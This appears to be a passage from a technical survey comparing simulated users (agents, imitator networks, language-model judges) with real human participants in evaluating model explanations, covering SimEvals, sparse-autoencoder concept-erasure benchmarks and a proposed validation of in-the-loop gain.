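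Enouen and Galhotra repeated the experiment for one type of model, whose concepts are written in words, with a language model in place of the people. The table shows the percent accuracy in the worst group.

| Repair method | Waterbirds, people | Waterbirds, language model | MetaShift, people | MetaShift, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Remove marked concepts | 13.9 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
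| Remove, then retrain normally | 33.2 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Mix in concept pictures only | 25.9 | 32.9 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Reweight images only | 55.6 | 61.9 | 87.3 | 84.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

The same six people's choices led to results ranging from 13.9% to 55.6% on Waterbirds, depending on how the researchers used those choices. So even if real people replaced the oracle, the gain would not measure the explanation alone, because it would still depend heavily on the retraining method.

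The people and the language model ranked the five repair methods in the same order on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, their rankings differed only in the order of two methods with nearly equal scores. This is encouraging for the use of simulated users, although the results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 16 points for the human sessions on Waterbirds.

The experiment is still indirect evidence about in-the-loop gain, because it ranked repair methods, while the gain is supposed to rank explainers. The language model also had an easier job than CFKD's oracle, because it judged concepts by their names. A person and a language model can both tell that "beach" describes a background and not a bird, but they might disagree more often about whether an altered photograph still shows a smile.

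## How well have other simulated users predicted real ones?

No known published work has compared a ranking of explainers by in-the-loop gain with one from a user study. But researchers have built simulated users for other kinds of explanation, and some have compared the results with those from real users.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) contains the most thorough check of whether simulated users predict real ones. Its method, SimEvals, trains a network called an agent on the information a participant in a user study would see. The agent's accuracy on new examples estimates how useful that information is.

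### How SimEvals works

The researcher chooses a task with a known correct answer, such as deciding whether a model learned from faulty data, and then follows three steps.

1. Generate many examples, each containing what a participant would see (the data, usually the model's prediction, and an explanation) together with the correct answer.
2. Train the agent to give the correct answer on some of the examples.
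3. Test it on the others.

Each kind of explanation gets its own agent, and one more agent works without explanations. If an agent with explanations does much better than the one without, its explanations contain information that helps with the task. Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to include in a user study, but say it should not replace the study.

They tried it on three tasks:

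- **Forward simulation** means predicting a model's output, in this case whether somebody in a census dataset earns more than $50,000.
- **Counterfactual reasoning** means judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased. Participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and said whether a longer piece would cost more.
- **Model debugging** means detecting a fault in the data behind a model. Here, someone had filled in missing ages with the average age.

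Chen and colleagues left counterfactual explanations out of the second task, despite its name, because a counterfactual can change several features at once, and then it doesn't show what one feature does on its own.

They tested four other kinds of explanation. LIME imitates the model near one example with a simple linear formula. SHAP gives each feature a share of the prediction, and the shares add up to the whole prediction. Anchors gives conditions under which the prediction stays the same. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can read each feature's contribution directly.

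The human results for forward simulation came from a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of information, and paid them $2.50 each. Participants answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

The table shows percent accuracy for agents with the most information, which was 1,000 training examples in the first two tasks and 1,000 records per example in the third. The margins for the second and third tasks are 95% confidence intervals.

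| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100.0 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 88.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Model debugging | SHAP | 100.0 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100.0 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
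| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| | Predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

### Where agents and people agreed

The agents predicted which explanations helped people. LIME was the best explanation for counterfactual reasoning and the worst for debugging, for both agents and people, so a simulation that always favoured the same explanation would have been wrong on one task. In the human results, the large differences between explanations were also statistically significant. LIME beat every alternative in counterfactual reasoning, and SHAP and GAM each beat LIME and the bare predictions in debugging.

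Small differences between agents' scores did not reliably predict differences between people's. In counterfactual reasoning, the agents with 1,000 training examples did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's scores were in the opposite order. With 16 training examples, about as many as people had, the agents' order matched people's. Neither result means much, because the three scores were too close to tell apart for either agents or people. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider only statistically significant differences between agents.

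The agreement on forward simulation is less impressive than it looks because the LIME explanation in Hase and Bansal's study included the linear formula's own prediction, which comes close to giving away the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent only the formula's weights, its accuracy with 16 training examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% for Anchors. LIME overtook Anchors again only at 1,000 examples. So the agents' ranking depended on what the researchers counted as part of the explanation.

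### Where they differed

People were much less accurate than the agents. In the counterfactual reasoning task, participants who saw LIME averaged 69.4%, while the agent was nearly perfect. Participants also varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many learned to use LIME but some never did. A single agent's score doesn't capture this variation, so we can't use it to estimate how many people an explanation would fail to help.

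An explanation can also mislead people in a way it cannot mislead an agent. With SHAP, participants were right only 41.4% of the time in counterfactual reasoning, with a confidence interval entirely below the 50% expected from guessing. In a pilot study, several participants assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, which SHAP does not imply. An agent that started with this assumption would learn from the correct answers to drop it. However, people who saw only predictions in the debugging task also scored below 50%, so the particular questions may have contributed to these low scores.

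Chen and colleagues list further limits of SimEvals. The extra information in a more complex explanation may help an agent but overwhelm a person. In their pilots, people struggled with three or more features, so the final furniture task had only two. SimEvals also leaves out screen layout and the wording of instructions, which affect people. It doesn't check whether an explanation describes the model accurately, so researchers have to test that separately.

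SimEvals has had little testing on images. Chen and colleagues recreated part of an earlier study in which people looked for faults in dog-breed classifiers. An agent that saw the classifier's predictions detected mislabelled training data with more than 95% accuracy, compared with 50–65% for agents that saw heatmaps. People in the original study had also relied on the predictions rather than the heatmaps. The original study also included classifiers with a spurious correlation, the most relevant case for in-the-loop gain, but Chen and colleagues could not recreate that part because the code was unavailable.

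### Learning from an explanation or judging it

A SimEvals agent has to learn to find the answer in the information it receives. If an explanation contains nothing useful, the agent should do no better than one without explanations. The oracle in CFKD, however, can already classify a face as smiling or not, whichever explainer made the picture, so its accuracy doesn't measure what information a counterfactual conveys.

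SimEvals has its own weakness, which is that it does not test the repair, whereas gain measures whether the errors disappeared. An agent may detect a fault perfectly from information that would not help fix it.

A researcher could use both methods on the tag classifier. She would train 200 smile classifiers, half on photographs in which the tag goes with the smile and half on photographs in which it doesn't. For each explainer, an agent would then learn to use the classifiers' counterfactuals to tell the two kinds apart. Chen and colleagues suggest giving an agent the original and the counterfactual together as one input, though they did not run such a test. With 100 counterfactuals per classifier, SCE would have to make 20,000 images, which would take about 12 days on one graphics processor at its measured speed.

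### Networks that learn to imitate a model

A simulated user can also learn from explanations and then be tested without them. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), this user is a network that learns to imitate the model being explained. The explained model is called the "teacher" in that paper but the "student" in CFKD.

In Pruthi and colleagues' main experiment, the explained model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The imitator received reviews, the model's answers, and explanations that marked the most influential 10% of words. It then predicted the model's answers to new reviews without explanations. Withholding explanations at test time prevents them from revealing the answer, as LIME's built-in prediction could in the forward simulation task. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this with a trivial explanation that marked the first words of positive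 reviews and the next few words of negative ones. It did not significantly improve the imitators in most tests and made them much worse in some.

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes the key assumption of this test, which is that good explanations should make the imitator more accurate than bad explanations or none. The results fit this assumption for some of the seven explanation methods. The most effective method was attention, which uses the weights the explained model gives to different words.

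Pruthi and colleagues then tried a similar task with 30 crowd workers. Each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and guessed the model's answers to the other 20. One group saw explanations from attention, another saw explanations from LIME, and a third saw randomly marked words. The table compares the workers' accuracy with that of one of the imitators, trained on 1,000 reviews.

| Explanation | Imitator | People |
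|---|---|---|
| Attention | 93.9% | 69.0% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.0% |

The simulated and human levels are not comparable, because the model had misclassified half of the reviews shown to people. The rankings should still match if the imitator is a good stand-in for people. But people did best with random words, although none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, so it neither confirms nor refutes the simulated ranking.

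The simulated rankings agreed fairly well with each other. Pruthi and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.52 across different imitators and ways of learning from explanations, so about 76% of the pairs of explanation methods were ranked in the same order. This is useful evidence of consistency, but several networks could produce similar rankings that differ from people's.

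Even this consistency is not guaranteed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a test that uses a judge with one that trains a smaller network to imitate a question-answering model. For explanations that state the importance of words in set phrases, the two tests' improvement scores were weakly or even negatively correlated. Two simulated users that rank explanations in opposite orders can't both be predicting what people would do.

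### Language models that predict ratings

Researchers have also simulated people's opinions of counterfactual explanations. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 scenarios with counterfactuals and collected ratings from 206 people on eight scales. They then fine-tuned language models to predict the average rating or an individual's rating.

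This simulated user learns directly from people's answers, so even a perfect copy of their ratings would reproduce the problems with those ratings. In the ACTER study, people rated counterfactuals as more useful even though the counterfactuals prevented no more crashes. A language model that learned from those participants would recommend the same explanations. Domnich and colleagues' method could make ratings cheaper to collect, but it would not test Bender and colleagues' claim that measured repair is a better guide than opinion.

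Thirty scenarios are also a small basis for judging unfamiliar explainers. Before using such a model on image counterfactuals, researchers would need to compare its ratings with people's ratings of altered photographs.

### Deleting features from a biased classifier

Outside image classification, the test most similar to in-the-loop gain is one for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. In SHIFT, a method Samuel Marks and others published in 2024, a person looks at the features that most influence a classifier and deletes those that should not matter for its task.

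*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an automatic score. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each feature was related to each concept, using text that activated the feature and words the feature made more likely. They then deleted the features it judged unrelated to the profession and tested the classifier on data with all combinations of gender and profession. In one case, deleting gender-related features raised accuracy from 59% to 90%, which would be a gain of 76%.

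Their own score has a different denominator:

score = (Acc_after − Acc_before) / (Acc_oracle − Acc_before)

The "oracle" is a classifier trained directly on the concept of interest. It sets the highest accuracy that the repair can be expected to reach and does not judge any features. The score is the gain divided by the gain at the oracle's accuracy, so it accounts for this limit, which the gain formula leaves out. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the oracle reaches 90%, the gain is 50% and this score is 67%.

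Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and compared the language model's judgements with their own. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. κ is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. If chance alone would make them agree half the time, these values would mean that they agreed on 72% and 79% of examples. The researchers had revised the language model's instructions after looking at where it disagreed with them, apparently on the same 60 examples, so agreement on new features could be lower.

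This comparison checks individual judgements, so it doesn't show whether people's choices would have ranked the autoencoders the same way. That would depend on whether the language model's mistakes affected some autoencoders more than others. Karvonen and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.81 between scores with and without the language model, and they considered the version without it a fast and good substitute for the original method.

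*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the test as one of eight, under the name spurious correlation removal. A program chooses the features by how much they influence a classifier, and no language model checks what the features mean. The original test used a person, but this version uses neither a person nor a simulated one, so it can measure how well an autoencoder separates concepts but not whether anyone could recognise the right features to delete.

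### A perfect explanation that scored badly

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later checked whether its scores measure what they should. He used artificial data made from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each of 35 trained autoencoders had recovered the true features and build a perfect autoencoder for comparison.

When the test deleted 10 features, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between the score and true quality also depended on the number of deleted features.

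| Features deleted | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

At 500 deletions, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On a real language model, scores at this setting also fell as the autoencoders trained longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test. His artificial data may differ from the inside of a real language model. The correlation at 10 deletions was reasonably good for this dataset, but it ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on variations of it.

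These results do not transfer directly to in-the-loop gain, which retrains a model instead of deleting features. But researchers could run the same kind of check on Square without recruiting anyone. For a student that relies on the background, the program that drew the images could also draw the ideal counterfactual, which has a different background and exactly the same square. If an explainer that produced distorted images achieved a clearly higher gain than these ideal counterfactuals, the gain would reflect something other than the quality of the explanation.

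### How to validate in-the-loop gain

The basic test is to run the loop twice on the same counterfactuals, once with the oracle's judgements and once with people's, and compare how the two runs rank the explainers.

Four explainers would be barely enough, because they can be ordered in only 24 ways and two unrelated rankings would match completely in about 4% of cases. A single swap between neighbours would make the agreement unconvincing. The following figures give the most swaps of this kind by which two rankings could differ and still agree more closely than 95% of unrelated pairs.

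| Explainers | Possible orders | Swaps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | None is enough |
| 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 |

The Berlin group has already tested six explainers, counting DiDAE and the diffusion autoencoder along with ACE, DiME, FastDiME and SCE. The comparison should cover several datasets, because SimEvals was most convincing where the best explanation changed from one task to another. If one explainer won on every dataset, the two rankings could too easily agree on first place.

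Measuring the gains reliably would also require repeated runs. Chanin calculates how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable, given the standard deviation over several runs. When that standard deviation comes from four runs, the threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations. FastDiME's standard deviation on Camelyon17 was 3.1 points, so two single runs with that much variation would have to differ by about 14 points. In October 2026, SCE led FastDiME there by only seven points. FastDiME's score was an average of four runs, which lowers the threshold to about 11 points if SCE varies equally, but the lead is still too small.

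If people replaced the oracle in the loop, the study would test only how they judge pictures, which they can do without discovering the student's fault. The study should therefore also ask separate participants to name the feature that the student wrongly depends on. Each would see one explainer's counterfactuals, while a comparison group would see only photographs and predictions. If the explainers with the highest gain also helped the most people name that feature, gain would have predicted a result that developers care about. If the rankings matched only when people judged the pictures, gain would be a good substitute for human labelling but not for a study of understanding.

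This second part needs larger groups than the 20 people per condition in SimEvals. If 70% of participants could name the tag with one explainer and 50% with another, the researchers would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing six explainers and a group without explanations would require 630 participants. At the $2.50 per participant that Chen and colleagues paid, this would cost about $1,600 for a task that crowd workers can do, such as judging smiles.
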